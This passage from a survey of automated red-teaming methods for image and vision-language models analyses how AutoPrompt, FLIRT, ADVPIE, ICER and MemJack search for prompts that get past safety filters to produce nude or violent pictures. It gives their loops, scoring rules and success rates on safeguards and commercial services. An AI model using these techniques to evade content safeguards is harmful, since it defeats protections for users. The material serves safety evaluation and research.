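Before the language model writes anything, AutoPrompt appends the same short phrase, written by Liu and colleagues, to every prompt. As the fixed-phrase row shows, that phrase alone succeeded on 32% of prompts against ESD and beat all three older attacks against AdvUnlearn. Training raised success rates considerably, most of all against SLD, but part of the result comes from a phrase that required no search.

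AutoPrompt's prompts were much more readable than those of the other methods. Their average perplexity was 167, against 2,776 for UnlearnDiffAtk, 4,599 for P4D and 11,646 for Ring-A-Bell, as measured by a language model that was not used in training. Most of this gain seems to come from having a language model write the text, since removing the perplexity penalty raised the average only to 198. Liu and colleagues report no test with a perplexity filter switched on, so the number of prompts one would block is unknown and would depend on its threshold.

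They also describe AutoPrompt as nearly three orders of magnitude faster than the older attacks. That is true once the model is trained: it took 41 seconds to attack the nudity test prompts, compared with 27.5 hours for Ring-A-Bell, 33 for UnlearnDiffAtk and 76.5 for P4D. But AutoPrompt first needs 13.5 hours of training for each safeguard, so on this test it was about twice as fast as Ring-A-Bell overall. The advantage grows with the number of prompts. The queries to the target model also happen during training. With the published settings, building one ending means judging 684 candidates, each of which needs at least one picture from the target, so a single pass through the 100 training prompts needs more than 68,000 pictures. Generating that many is feasible on a model the tester runs locally but would be conspicuous on a commercial service.

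Because it needs no gradients, AutoPrompt can attack models with quite different architectures. Liu and colleagues show unsafe pictures from SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3.5, FLUX.1, Midjourney and the commercial service Leonardo.Ai, and report that prompts found on Stable Diffusion 3.5 also worked on the commercial platforms. They give only examples for these systems, and report success rates only for safeguards added to Stable Diffusion 1.4.

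## Experiments that carry a few successes forward: FLIRT and ADVPIE

AutoPrompt uses past attacks to retrain the language model that generates new ones. Putting the past attacks in the model's prompt instead takes less computation and leaves its weights unchanged. This relies on in-context learning, in which a language model given a few examples of a task in its prompt will usually produce another of the same kind. The examples influence the model only while they are in the prompt, so changing them changes what it generates next.

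*FLIRT* (Mehrabi, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), short for "feedback loop in-context red teaming", uses in-context learning to attack image generators. It needs only the images the target generates.

### FLIRT's loop and update rules

The language model's prompt contains a one-line instruction and four examples of image prompts, called exemplars, which people write by hand at the start. Each round then goes as follows:

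1. The language model writes a new image prompt in the manner of the exemplars.
2. The target draws a picture from it.
3. NudeNet and Q16 each estimate the probability that the picture is unsafe. The attempt succeeds if either estimate passes 0.5.
4. After a success, an update rule determines whether the new prompt replaces one of the exemplars.

Mehrabi and colleagues tried four update rules:

- First-in-first-out treats the exemplars as a queue. The new prompt joins at the end and the oldest exemplar drops out, so four successes are enough to remove everything people wrote.
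- Last-in-first-out treats them as a stack. Each success replaces the previous one, and the other exemplars never change.
- Scoring puts the new prompt in the list only if that raises the list's total score.
- Scoring with last-in-first-out replaces only the most recent exemplar, and only if the score rises. If the list goes four rounds without a change, the rule makes the replacement anyway.

The score of a list $X=(x_1,\dots,x_m)$ is a weighted sum of up to three objectives:

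$$\text{Score}(X)=\lambda_1\sum_{l}\big[N(x_l)+Q(x_l)\big]+\lambda_2\sum_{l<j}\big[1-\text{sim}(x_l,x_j)\big]+\lambda_3\sum_{l}\big[1-\text{tox}(x_l)\big]$$

The first sum measures effectiveness, where $N$ and $Q$ are the NudeNet and Q16 probabilities for the picture that each exemplar produced. The second measures diversity, using the similarity between the exemplars' sentence embeddings. The third favours prompts that an automatic rater scores as less toxic. When only effectiveness counts, each exemplar has its own score. If the four exemplars score 1.7, 1.4, 1.1 and 0.8, a new prompt with a score of 1.2 replaces the one that scored 0.8. The diversity term depends on pairs of exemplars, so the software has to try the new prompt in every position and keep the highest-scoring list.

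The formula likely steers the search toward nudity, because nudity can raise both the NudeNet and Q16 scores, for a total of nearly 2, while violence without nudity can raise only the Q16 score. The success rate counts both equally. The diversity term also compares the exemplars only with each other, whereas the novelty rewards of Hong and colleagues compared each new prompt with all the earlier ones. FLIRT can therefore have four very different exemplars and still write the same new prompt repeatedly.

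### FLIRT against the stochastic few-shot baseline

Mehrabi and colleagues used GPT-Neo, a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, to write the prompts. They attacked Stable Diffusion 1.4 and the four presets of SLD. They ran each update rule for 1,000 rounds from each of three sets of starting exemplars, or seeds, which openly describe sexual or violent scenes. The first set is detailed, the second covers similar subjects in fewer words, and the third is new.

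They compared FLIRT with a method called stochastic few-shot generation, from Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*. Perez and colleagues wanted to find questions that made a chatbot reply offensively. They had a language model write 500,000 questions from an instruction alone, and 3.7% of them succeeded. They then drew five of these questions at a time as exemplars for new ones, choosing each with probability proportional to

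$$e^{\,r/T},\qquad T=\tfrac{1}{10}$$

where $r$ is a classifier's probability that the reply was offensive. At this temperature $T$, a question with $r=1$ is about 22,000 times as likely to be drawn as one with $r=0$. The new questions drew offensive replies more often and were about as varied as the old ones.

The pool in this method never changes, while FLIRT can use each new success to find the next. For the comparison, Mehrabi and colleagues replaced $r$ with the average of the NudeNet and Q16 probabilities and built a pool of only 1,000 prompts. As they point out, no temperature helps if the pool contains no good examples, and a pool of 1,000 is much more likely to lack them than one of 500,000. They also generated the pool from the instruction alone, so the baseline lacked the advantage FLIRT got from its hand-written exemplars.

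The table gives the percentage of prompts that produced an unsafe picture, averaged over the three seed sets. The percentage of unique prompts is in parentheses.

| Target | First-in-first-out | Last-in-first-out | Scoring | Scoring with last-in-first-out | Stochastic few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 54.2 (40.3) | 63.1 (94.2) | 85.2 (57.1) | 69.7 (97.3) | 33.6 (97.8) |
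| SLD, weak | 61.6 (46.9) | 61.3 (96.6) | 79.4 (71.6) | 68.2 (97.1) | 34.4 (97.3) |
| SLD, medium | 54.7 (66.8) | 49.8 (96.8) | 90.8 (30.8) | 56.3 (95.1) | 23.9 (98.7) |
| SLD, strong | 67.3 (33.3) | 38.8 (96.3) | 84.6 (38.1) | 41.8 (91.9) | 18.6 (99.1) |
| SLD, maximum | 46.7 (47.3) | 33.3 (97.2) | 41.0 (88.8) | 34.6 (96.8) | 14.1 (98.0) |

The scoring rule, which here counted only effectiveness, has the highest success rate on every target except SLD at maximum. On the unprotected model it succeeds 85.2% of the time, against 33.6% for the baseline, but part of that lead comes from the seed exemplars. When Mehrabi and colleagues started from four harmless exemplars, the scoring rule still succeeded more than 40% of the time on this model. When two of the four were unsafe, its success rate exceeded 90%. The feedback loop therefore helps, but its advantage over the baseline looks far smaller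 with harmless seeds.

The wording of the seeds also affects the results. On the unprotected model, the scoring rule reached 93.2% with the detailed first set and 69.5% with the shorter second set. The other rules were often less stable. Across the three sets, the standard deviation was 26.7 points for last-in-first-out, which keeps most of its seeds throughout, on the unprotected model, and 31.5 points for first-in-first-out on SLD's weak setting. With only three sets and this much variation, the averages can't reliably rank rules that are a few points apart.

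The scoring column is also a poor guide to how well the safeguards work. Its success rate for SLD's medium setting is 90.8%, higher than for the model with no protection. Under last-in-first-out, where nearly all the prompts differ, success falls from 63.1% to 33.3% as the protection gets stronger, as expected. The low share of unique prompts under the scoring rule helps explain the 90.8%, because a prompt that worked on the medium setting could be counted many times.

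### The number of different failures

A second experiment shows how misleading the success rate can be when a method repeats its prompts. Mehrabi and colleagues turned on Stable Diffusion's output filter and repeated the attacks with the first seed set. On SLD's weak setting, first-in-first-out succeeded on 80.9% of prompts and last-in-first-out on 48.2%. But only 5.8% of the first-in-first-out prompts were unique, compared with 97.3% for last-in-first-out.

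In 1,000 rounds, first-in-first-out therefore produced at most 58 different prompts, so it can't have found more than 58 different failures. Last-in-first-out had 482 successes and only 27 repeats. Even if all 27 repeats were successes, at least 455 different prompts worked. So last-in-first-out found at least 7.8 times as many different failures, despite its much lower success rate.

The same reasoning works for any run that reports both figures. If $S$ of $N$ attempts succeed and the run contains $U$ different prompts, the number $D$ of different successful prompts satisfies

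$$S-(N-U)\ \le\ D\ \le\ \min(S,U)$$

On the unprotected model without the filter, the scoring rule found an average of 423 to 571 different successful prompts per run, while scoring with last-in-first-out found 670 to 697. Here too, the rule with the highest success rate did not find the most failures. It still found more than the stochastic few-shot baseline, which can't have found more than 336.

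Mehrabi and colleagues attribute the repetition to the scoring rule's success, because once the language model has a strong prompt, it keeps writing the same prompt or a similar one. The rule doesn't prevent this when only effectiveness counts, since a copy of a good exemplar also scores well and can replace a weaker exemplar. Raising the weight on diversity produced more unique prompts but fewer successes.

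How much a run repeats itself also depends on the language model. Under the scoring rule, 90.5% of the prompts that BLOOM (3 billion parameters) wrote against the unprotected model were unique, but only 3.9% were unique against SLD's weak setting. The success rates were almost the same, at 85.5% and 86.6%, so nobody could tell from them that the second run had mostly repeated its prompts.

A search can also collapse onto similar prompts without repeating any of them exactly. Perez and colleagues used reinforcement learning to raise the share of offensive replies to over 40%, but 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible". In a count of unique prompts, hundreds of variations on this question would count as separate discoveries. The lower bound of 455 for last-in-first-out is therefore a count of different wordings, which may involve far fewer kinds of failure.

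In *GenBreak*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) add picture similarity to Hong and colleagues' measures of wording and meaning. This matters because many different prompts can produce much the same scene. They train a language model with a reward for each kind of variety, and compare each new prompt and picture only with recent ones. They argue that comparing with the whole history could make the model abandon attacks that still work.

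### Toxicity and transfer

FLIRT's third objective, low toxicity, is meant to get prompts past a text filter. Mehrabi and colleagues tested it with the first seed set, giving it half the weight of effectiveness. They measured toxicity with Perspective API, a service that rates text for abusive language, and counted a prompt as toxic if it scored above 0.5.

| Target | Toxic prompts, without the objective | Toxic prompts, with it | Success rate, without it | Success rate, with it |
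|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 82.7% | 6.7% | 93.2% | 53.6% |
| SLD, weak | 43.6% | 0.0% | 84.7% | 98.2% |
| SLD, medium | 11.5% | 0.4% | 82.0% | 72.7% |
| SLD, strong | 1.2% | 0.5% | 86.8% | 70.0% |
| SLD, maximum | 18.8% | 1.8% | 36.2% | 21.6% |

The change lowered the success rate by about 40 points on the unprotected model but raised it to 98.2% on SLD's weak setting. The increase could be another case of a search settling on a few prompts, but the comparison includes no count of unique prompts to check this.

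A prompt with a low toxicity score can also still read as harmful, because a plain description of a violent scene need not contain abusive language. FLIRT's results show that its prompts could get past a filter based on Perspective API, but not that a moderator would let them through.

To measure transfer, Mehrabi and colleagues took prompts found with the scoring rule on one target and tried them on the others. Prompts found on the unprotected model worked 93.8% of the time on SLD's weak setting and 54.7% on its maximum setting. Prompts found on the maximum setting worked 86.7% of the time on the unprotected model. Prompts found on SLD's strong setting transferred best, working 99.4% of the time on the unprotected model and 97.9% on the medium setting.

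These rates are high, but the targets differ mainly in how strongly SLD guides them, so the test provides little evidence about transfer to a model with a different architecture or to a commercial service. If the test included repeated prompts, a few wordings could account for much of each percentage.

### ADVPIE

Critics of FLIRT often object to its seed prompts. Ma, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automatic Red Teaming for Implicit Vulnerabilities of Text-to-Image Models* that a search starting from openly unsafe prompts will miss subtler weaknesses. They look for implicit adversarial prompts, which read as harmless but yield an unsafe image. Their method, ADVPIE, starts from harmless prompts and rewrites them round by round, without training any model.

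ADVPIE uses two vision-language models. One, a version of LLaVA, writes the prompts. The other, Gemma 3, judges the prompt and the picture separately, giving each a label, a score from −1 to 1 and a written reason. The software carries information from one round to the next in three ways:

- It keeps a list of the prompts whose pictures have scored as most harmful so far, and shows them to the writer as examples.
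- It compares the harmfulness scores of the last two pictures, so the writer can tell whether its latest change helped.
- It adjusts the probability of each token according to how well earlier prompts containing that token did.

The adjustment begins with a single score for each prompt, $s=0.8\,s^{\text{img}}-0.2\,s^{\text{txt}}$, which should be highest when a harmless-looking prompt leads to a harmful picture. Every token in the prompt receives this score, and the software averages each token's scores over all the prompts it has appeared in. A language model chooses its next token by giving every token in its vocabulary a number, called a logit, and turning these numbers into probabilities. ADVPIE changes the logit $\ell_i$ of token $i$ to

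$$\ell_i'=\ell_i+\alpha\,\bar s\,\sigma\left[\frac{1}{1+\beta n}\right]^{\mathbf 1[\bar s>0]}$$

Here $\bar s$ is the token's average score, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of all the logits at that point, and $n$ is evidently the number of times the token has come up before. Both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are 0.5. The exponent is 1 for tokens with a positive average and 0 for the rest, so only the bonuses shrink as a token is reused.

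Suppose $\sigma$ is 3. A token with an average of 0.6 gets a bonus of 0.6 after one use, which multiplies its odds by about 1.8. After six uses, the bonus falls to 0.225 and the factor to about 1.25. A token with an average of −0.6 always gets a penalty of 0.9, which multiplies its odds by about 0.4. ADVPIE therefore keeps avoiding words that failed but gradually stops favouring words that worked, which should reduce the kind of repetition seen in FLIRT.

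This assigns credit crudely, because a word that had nothing to do with a harmful picture gets the same score as the word that caused it. Averaging over many prompts helps, but only for words that occur often. The published description is also inconsistent, because the formula requires a text score that rises with harmfulness, while the printed instructions tell the judge to give 1 to a completely safe prompt and −1 to an unsafe one. Unless the code reverses the sign, the formula would reward openly unsafe wording.

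For the main experiment, Ma and colleagues had GPT-4o write 30 harmless prompts for each of 11 categories, from hate and violence to political content and spam. Each method had 20 rounds to rewrite these prompts, with three pictures generated per prompt. A prompt succeeded if OpenAI's Moderation API classified its text as safe and a judge flagged at least one of its pictures. Gemma was one of the judges, but it had also guided ADVPIE's search, so the figures here come from LLaVA Guard, a separate safety classifier.

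| Target | FLIRT, modified | ADVPIE |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, tuned for safety | 24.1% | 24.7% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, tuned for safety | 21.1% | 23.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 43.4% | 45.4% |
| FLUX.1-schnell | 40.5% | 49.6% |

ADVPIE leads clearly on FLUX and by a small margin elsewhere, and the size of the lead depends on the judge. Ma and colleagues also modified the FLIRT in this table, giving it ADVPIE's writer and a score that took the text into account as well, but keeping FLIRT's own openly unsafe seeds. Their comparison measures success rates, so it doesn't show which method found more distinct failures.

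Not all of ADVPIE's successful prompts look harmless. Several of the examples that Ma and colleagues print from a commercial Stable Diffusion service describe blood and injury outright. They count as implicit because the service accepted them.

Ma and colleagues then removed parts of ADVPIE one at a time and tested each version on sexual content with the safety-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1. The last column below shows the success rate divided by the share of prompts that passed the text filter.

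| Version | Passed the text filter | Succeeded | Succeeded, of those that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 54.8% | 36.7% | 67% |
| Without the token adjustment | 45.2% | 25.2% | 56% |
| Without the written reasons | 47.2% | 28.8% | 61% |
| Without the score-based guidance | 37.8% | 21.3% | 56% |
| Without any feedback | 48.3% | 25.7% | 53% |

Removing the score-based guidance, which Ma and colleagues describe as the memory of past successes, hurt results the most. It hurt them even more than removing all the feedback, which is odd because the version without feedback also lacks the guidance. Ma and colleagues suggest that without concrete examples the writer drifts towards prompts that are either ineffective or too explicit. The last column supports the idea that prompts become too explicit. Those that passed the filter did about as well in both versions, but far fewer passed when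 only the guidance was missing. Perhaps a writer that still receives the judge's reasons, but has no examples of subtle wording, writes more direct prompts.

The data may be too limited to support that explanation. With 30 prompts and 20 rounds, each version made 600 attempts, of which 128 succeeded in one version and 154 in the other. Attempts derived from the same starting prompt also tend to succeed or fail together. The drop from 220 successes in the complete version is large enough to take seriously, but the comparison covers only one category on one model.

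### The limits of a short list

FLIRT's four exemplars are too few to include one for each of the seven I2P categories. When a new success replaces an old one, the old prompt stays in the experiment's records but no longer influences the search, even if it was the only example of its kind. The scoring rule discards the weakest exemplar, which may well be the most unusual. ADVPIE ranks its list by harmfulness, so several versions of one extreme scene could fill it. Its token averages cover a longer history, but they record only how well individual words did, not how the words worked together.

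Each update rule also involves a trade-off between dependence on the seeds and drift. First-in-first-out soon discards the hand-written seeds, and Mehrabi and colleagues warn that later prompts can then depart from the original intent. Last-in-first-out avoids this by keeping most of the seeds, so whoever writes them largely determines what the search explores. However, many of the prompts FLIRT generated shared little wording with the seeds, so it was doing more than paraphrasing them.

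FLIRT also makes almost no use of failures, because its exemplars usually stay the same after a safe picture or a refusal. ADVPIE does use refusals, by lowering the scores of the words in the refused prompt. Cao, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Red-Teaming Text-to-Image Systems by Rule-based Preference Modeling*, retrain their language model on comparisons between attempts, including failed ones. They rank an unsafe picture above both a safe picture and a refusal, but don't rank a safe picture above a refusal, because a refusal suggests that the system detected unsafe content and the prompt may have been close to working.

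A longer memory would keep more old successes, but a language model can take only a limited number of exemplars at once, so the software would need a way to choose among them. Chin and colleagues designed ICER to make that choice, and they criticize FLIRT for its hand-written exemplars and rule-of-thumb updates.

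## Experiments with a growing store of past attacks: ICER

FLIRT discards an old attack when a newer one replaces it in the list. ICER instead keeps its successful attacks in a store that grows during the run, and picks three of them as exemplars each time it rewrites a prompt. Chin and colleagues first posted the work in November 2024 as *In-Context Experience Replay Facilitates Safety Red-Teaming of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, and have since revised and retitled it. The term "experience replay" comes from reinforcement learning, where it means something slightly different.

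### Experience replay with and without training

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions bring rewards. In *Self-Improving Reactive Agents Based on Reinforcement Learning, Planning and Teaching*, Lin (1992) trained simulated agents that saved their experiences and learned from them again later. Because gathering experience takes time, learning from each experience only once is wasteful.

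The technique became standard with deep Q-networks, which Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2015) trained to play Atari games in *Human-Level Control through Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Each stored experience has four parts: the situation $s$, the action $a$, the reward $r$ and the next situation $s'$. A network $Q$ with weights $\theta$ estimates how much reward will eventually follow from each action. Training draws old experiences at random from the memory $D$ and adjusts the weights to reduce

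$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a,r,s')\sim D}\Big[\big(r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a';\theta^-)-Q(s,a;\theta)\big)^2\Big]$$

Here $\theta^-$ is a slightly older copy of the weights, and $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less than immediate ones. The random draws matter because successive moments of a game look almost the same, and a network that learned from them in order would keep adjusting to whatever had just happened.

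ICER has no such training step because it relies on in-context learning, as FLIRT does. AutoPrompt is closer to experience replay in the original sense because it fine-tunes its language model on a buffer of successful endings.

Because ICER does not train on its stored attacks, each one influences only the rewrites in which it appears as an exemplar. A deep Q-network, by contrast, samples its memory many thousands of times and updates its weights each time. ICER has room for only three exemplars, and there may be hundreds of candidates, so it has to rely on its rule for choosing exemplars for much of what a deep Q-network gets from training.

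A deep Q-network learns from bad moves as well as good ones, because the formula above applies to any reward. ICER, by contrast, shows the language model only successes. A failed attempt affects later ones only by making the exemplars used to generate it less likely to appear again.

### Choosing exemplars with Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling, which Thompson proposed in 1933 for choosing between two treatments whose success rates are unknown, is a compromise between choosing the three exemplars with the best record so far and choosing at random. Choosing by record alone might mean that an exemplar that failed the first time is never tried again, even if the failure was bad luck. Choosing at random avoids this but tries useless exemplars as often as useful ones.

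It treats the usefulness of exemplar $i$ as an unknown probability $p_i$, the chance that an attempt using that exemplar will succeed. What the software currently believes about $p_i$ is a Beta distribution, with density

$$f(p_i)\propto p_i^{\,a_i-1}(1-p_i)^{\,b_i-1}$$

and mean $a_i/(a_i+b_i)$. Beta(1, 1) is flat, which means that every value from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. In the standard version, each success adds 1 to $a_i$ and each failure adds 1 to $b_i$. The distribution narrows as evidence accumulates, so Beta(2, 2) and Beta(20, 20) both have a mean of 0.5 but the second expresses far more certainty.

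A round of ICER goes like this:

1. The software draws one random value from each exemplar's Beta distribution and selects the three exemplars with the highest values.
2. Zephyr-7B, an open language model with about 7 billion parameters, sees these three and rewrites the prompt under test.
3. The target produces pictures from the new prompt. A similarity check rejects the attempt if the result has strayed too far from the picture for the original prompt.
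4. An automatic judge decides whether the result is unsafe.
5. The software updates its beliefs about the exemplars, and a successful attack joins the store.

Suppose the store holds four exemplars. A has a good record, B a mixed one, and C a poor one. D is new and starts at Beta(1, 1). The fourth column shows one possible set of random draws.

| Exemplar | Belief | Mean | Value drawn | Belief after a success | Belief after a failure |
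|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Beta(9, 3) | 0.75 | 0.68 | Beta(10, 3), mean 0.77 | Beta(9, 4), mean 0.69 |
| B | Beta(4, 4) | 0.50 | 0.41 | Beta(5, 4), mean 0.56 | Beta(4, 5), mean 0.44 |
| C | Beta(2, 8) | 0.20 | 0.24 | Not shown, so unchanged | Not shown, so unchanged |
| D | Beta(1, 1) | 0.50 | 0.83 | Beta(2, 1), mean 0.67 | Beta(1, 2), mean 0.33 |

D, A and B have the highest values, so Zephyr receives those three. If the attack succeeds, the new prompt becomes a fifth exemplar, and ICER adds a belief about it. The result changes the belief about D much more than the belief about A, because the belief about A already includes ten results.

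With these beliefs, C would still be selected in about a quarter of rounds, mostly because the value drawn for a new exemplar like D is often low. Selection matters more in a large store, where most exemplars are left out of each round.

A large store can also have the opposite problem, too many untested exemplars. If A competed with 100 of them, some would almost always draw values close to 1, and A would be chosen less than once in a hundred rounds despite its good record. In practice, the store doesn't grow that fast. Against ESD, ICER needed roughly nine iterations for each prompt it broke, so it had about 27 exemplar places to fill for each new exemplar.

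ICER's estimates of how well each exemplar works are less precise than the mathematics implies. Thompson sampling was designed for options that each produce their own result, but here three exemplars share the result of one attempt. A weak exemplar that often appears beside strong ones can therefore build up a good record. The result also depends on the prompt under test, since some prompts are much easier to turn into a successful attack. Each exemplar's Beta distribution describes only its overall chance of success, so it can't record that the exemplar works well for beach scenes and badly for portraits.

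The method also doesn't check whether two exemplars are nearly the same. Suppose 50 of the 60 exemplars in a store are versions of one trick, and all 60 have the same belief distribution. Versions of that trick will then fill all three places in 57% of rounds. A trick that works early adds more versions of itself to the store, which give it more chances to appear.

This matters less for ICER's success rate than it did for FLIRT's, because ICER works through a fixed list of prompts and can break each one only once. Most of the variety in its results therefore comes from the list.

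### Results on six safeguards

Chin and colleagues tested ICER on 466 nudity prompts and 216 violence prompts, selected because their original wording had failed against the safeguards under test. They attacked copies of Stable Diffusion 1.4 with six different safeguards, including ESD, SLD at its maximum setting, RECE and AdvUnlearn, and compared ICER with seven other attack methods.

The table gives the results for nudity on two of the safeguards. The counts are worked out from the percentages.

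| Safeguard | ICER | FLIRT | Prompts broken, of 466 (ICER and FLIRT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 48.71% | 34.55% | 227 and 161 |
| AdvUnlearn | 17.60% | 6.22% | 82 and 29 |

ICER broke 66 more prompts than FLIRT on ESD and 53 more on AdvUnlearn. The AdvUnlearn gap is more striking because ICER broke nearly three times as many prompts as FLIRT on a safeguard that its developers trained specifically against attacks. AdvUnlearn still held up much better than ESD, as it did against AutoPrompt.

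FLIRT, as Mehrabi and colleagues published it, invents new prompts rather than working through a list, so scoring it on 466 given prompts requires some adaptation. Its score may be weaker partly because it wasn't built for this task.

ICER has an advantage over the other methods on several safeguards, but it is less uniform than Chin and colleagues claim. They say that ICER leads by at least 10%, but their own results contradict this for nudity prompts against RECE and violence prompts against AdvUnlearn.

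The ESD and AdvUnlearn figures both work out as shares of the same 466 prompts, so they are easier to compare with each other than P4D's figures, which used a separate set of prompts for each safeguard. But a shared set can make a weak safeguard look better than it is, because any prompt that produced an unsafe picture on the weakest model in its original wording was dropped from the test for all models. The rates therefore measure only how well each safeguard handles rewrites of prompts it had already passed.

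### How much of the gain comes from replay

In one comparison on ESD, the store seems to greatly increase the success rate. The rate was 15.24% with fixed exemplars written by hand in advance, 43.35% with stored attacks chosen at random, and 48.71% with stored attacks chosen by Thompson sampling.

But the first and last of these figures come from different amounts of searching. The handcrafted exemplars had one pass through the 466 prompts, while the full method ran for 2,000 iterations, or about 4.3 attempts per prompt if each iteration used one prompt.

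Extra attempts alone could account for the whole difference. If handcrafted exemplars had the same 15.24% chance on every prompt and every attempt, then after 4.3 attempts each they would have broken

$$1-(1-0.1524)^{4.3}\approx 51\%$$

of the prompts, slightly more than ICER did. The true figure would be lower, because prompts differ in difficulty and the ones that survive the first attempt tend to be the hard ones. In the extreme case, where the same 71 prompts succeed every time and the others never do, repetition would add nothing. So handcrafted exemplars with ICER's budget would have reached somewhere between 15% and 51%. Running them for the full 2,000 iterations would show how much of ICER's lead comes from the store.

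The 15.24% is close to what random changes to a prompt can achieve. In the P4D experiments, inserting random tokens into nudity prompts that ESD had handled safely led to unsafe images for 14.13% of them. That test used different prompts, a lower threshold for nudity and no similarity check, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but some of the 15.24% may not be due to the exemplars.

In a fairer test, where every version gets one pass, replay added only about 2 to 9 percentage points on nudity, depending on the safeguard. Even a 9-point gain would raise the handcrafted figure for ESD to only about 24%, so at least half of the final 48.71% must come from the later iterations.

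The one-pass test may underestimate how much the store helps, though. Early in a run, the store holds few successes, and the software has little data on which of them are useful. If replay gets better as the store grows, most of the benefit would appear after the first pass, but there are no figures for the handcrafted version beyond that pass to compare with.

If both versions had the same number of attempts, Thompson sampling accounts for the difference between 43.35% and 48.71%. That is 25 prompts out of 466, or about 1.6 standard errors if the two runs are treated as independent samples, so it could be due to chance. Testing both versions on the same prompts makes the comparison somewhat more precise than this estimate suggests. Still, on ESD, the evidence that having a store helps is stronger than the evidence that using Thompson sampling to choose from it helps.

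ICER uses three pictures from the target per iteration, so 2,000 iterations need 6,000 pictures, compared with more than 68,000 for a single pass of AutoPrompt's training. ICER also needs no training before it can start on a new safeguard.

Chin and colleagues also extended their runs until no new successes appeared. This makes the result less dependent on an arbitrary cut-off, but the tester still has to decide how long to wait for another success. If each attempt on a difficult prompt has a 1% chance of success, 50 attempts in a row will fail about 60% of the time. When successes stop, Zephyr has no easy ones left to find with those exemplars. Another language model or set of exemplars might succeed on more of the same prompts.

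### What the similarity check preserves

Chin and colleagues say the similarity check, which cut PEZ's success rate to under 10%, preserves the intent of the original prompt. Whether it does depends on the picture used for comparison. This appears to be the one the *protected* model generates from the original prompt, which is harmless because the test includes only prompts the safeguards had handled.

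Suppose someone writes a prompt to get a nude portrait in a studio, and the protected model draws a clothed person in a studio. If the rewritten prompt produces a nude in the same pose and setting, the two pictures may be similar enough for the attempt to pass. A nude with a different pose, background or style may fail, even if it fits the original request equally well. The check therefore measures how much of the harmless picture is preserved, including details the writer never asked for. It gives little evidence of whether the unsafe element is the one the writer had in mind.

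PEZ's poor result likewise shows that its pictures were far from the protected model's pictures, which doesn't necessarily mean they were far from what the prompts described. The problem is worse when a safeguard changes the whole composition, because an attack could then recover the intended picture exactly and still fail the check.

P4D avoids this by comparing its results with the unsafe image that the unprotected model generates from the original prompt. That image is closer to what the prompt's author intended, at least when the unprotected model follows the prompt well. This method requires a second model without safeguards, but anyone testing safeguards on Stable Diffusion 1.4 has one available.

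The check is still useful because it requires each result to resemble a different starting picture. Without it, ICER could repeat one reliable trick for all 466 prompts and count the same scene 466 times. Passing the check is better evidence that the successes involve different scenes than that they carry out different people's intentions.

### Readable prompts and commercial services

Chin and colleagues describe ICER's prompts as interpretable, and since a language model writes them, they read as ordinary descriptions. The experiments with AutoPrompt suggested that this also lowers perplexity, so a filter that looks for gibberish would probably catch few of them. Readable prompts also help the developer because they can show which wording or situation the safeguard misses, while a string of unrelated tokens shows only that a weakness exists.

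ICER's prompts are readable, but ordinary users would not necessarily write them. They come from a search that rewards unsafe pictures, and the search started from prompts in the nudity and violence categories. The results are therefore better evidence about users who are willing to rephrase a request several times than about users who come across unsafe pictures by accident.

Because ICER's prompts are readable text, they can also be tried on services whose text encoders have little in common with Stable Diffusion's. They succeeded 35.58% of the time on DALL·E 3 and 41.35% on Midjourney. P4D's success rates were 8.77% and 30.70%, but they were measured with different prompts and at a different time.

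The ICER paper does not specify who or what judged the pictures from these two services. NudeNet, a vision-language model and a person can classify the same picture differently, particularly when a service removes some of the nudity but leaves a suggestive scene. Readers therefore can't treat the two figures as human-verified success rates, or compare them properly with the results on Stable Diffusion.

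The test was probably small as well. The smallest number of cases that could give both percentages is 104, with 37 successes on DALL·E 3 and 43 on Midjourney. With 104 cases, each rate would have a margin of error of about 9 points, so the six extra successes on Midjourney wouldn't show that it was less safe than DALL·E 3. The figures still suggest that some weaknesses found on a 2022 model carried over to systems with quite different designs.

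### Storing strategies instead of prompts

*AutoDAN-Turbo*, a red-teaming method for text models, also builds on its past attacks. It keeps a library of the strategies it discovers and reuses them on other models. Each strategy describes a general approach, whereas ICER's exemplars are particular attacks, and the language model has to infer what they have in common.

An exemplar preserves the exact wording, which may be what made the attack work, but the language model may copy its subject matter instead of its technique. A strategy is easier to apply to an unfamiliar request, but its description may be wrong about why the attack worked. A library of strategies also makes repetition easier to see, because fifty versions of one trick can share a single entry.

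*Every Picture Tells a Dangerous Story* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines the two in a system called MemJack. It attacks vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, by pairing an ordinary photograph with a question that leads the model to a harmful answer. Its memory records the object in the photograph that each attack used, along with the attack's goal and strategy.

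MemJack deals with a limitation of ICER's beliefs by taking the current case into account. It ranks each stored entry $i$ by

$$\text{Score}_i=(1-\lambda)\,\text{sim}_i+\lambda\,Q_i,\qquad Q_i\leftarrow Q_i+\beta\,(r-Q_i)$$

where $\text{sim}_i$ measures how closely the stored case resembles the new photograph and goal, and $Q_i$ is a running estimate of how well the entry works. After each use, $Q_i$ moves part of the way towards the latest result $r$. An entry can therefore rank highly for one photograph and poorly for another, which a single Beta distribution per exemplar does not allow.

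The running estimate gives recent results more weight than old ones, so it can adapt if the target changes. But it doesn't record how many results it is based on, so an entry with one result can have the same $Q_i$ as an entry with a hundred. Thompson sampling would give the less-tested entry more chances. MemJack instead gets variety by switching strategies after repeated refusals and making the language model's choices more random as failures increase.

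Chen and colleagues ran MemJack on 5,000 photographs, with up to 20 attempts each, and got at least one unsafe answer from the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-Plus for 71.48% of them. They used the same classifier to guide the search and to label answers as unsafe. In a random sample of 1,000 final answers, that classifier labeled 687 unsafe, and two other language models labeled 626 and 709 unsafe, so the result doesn't depend heavily on which model labels the answers.

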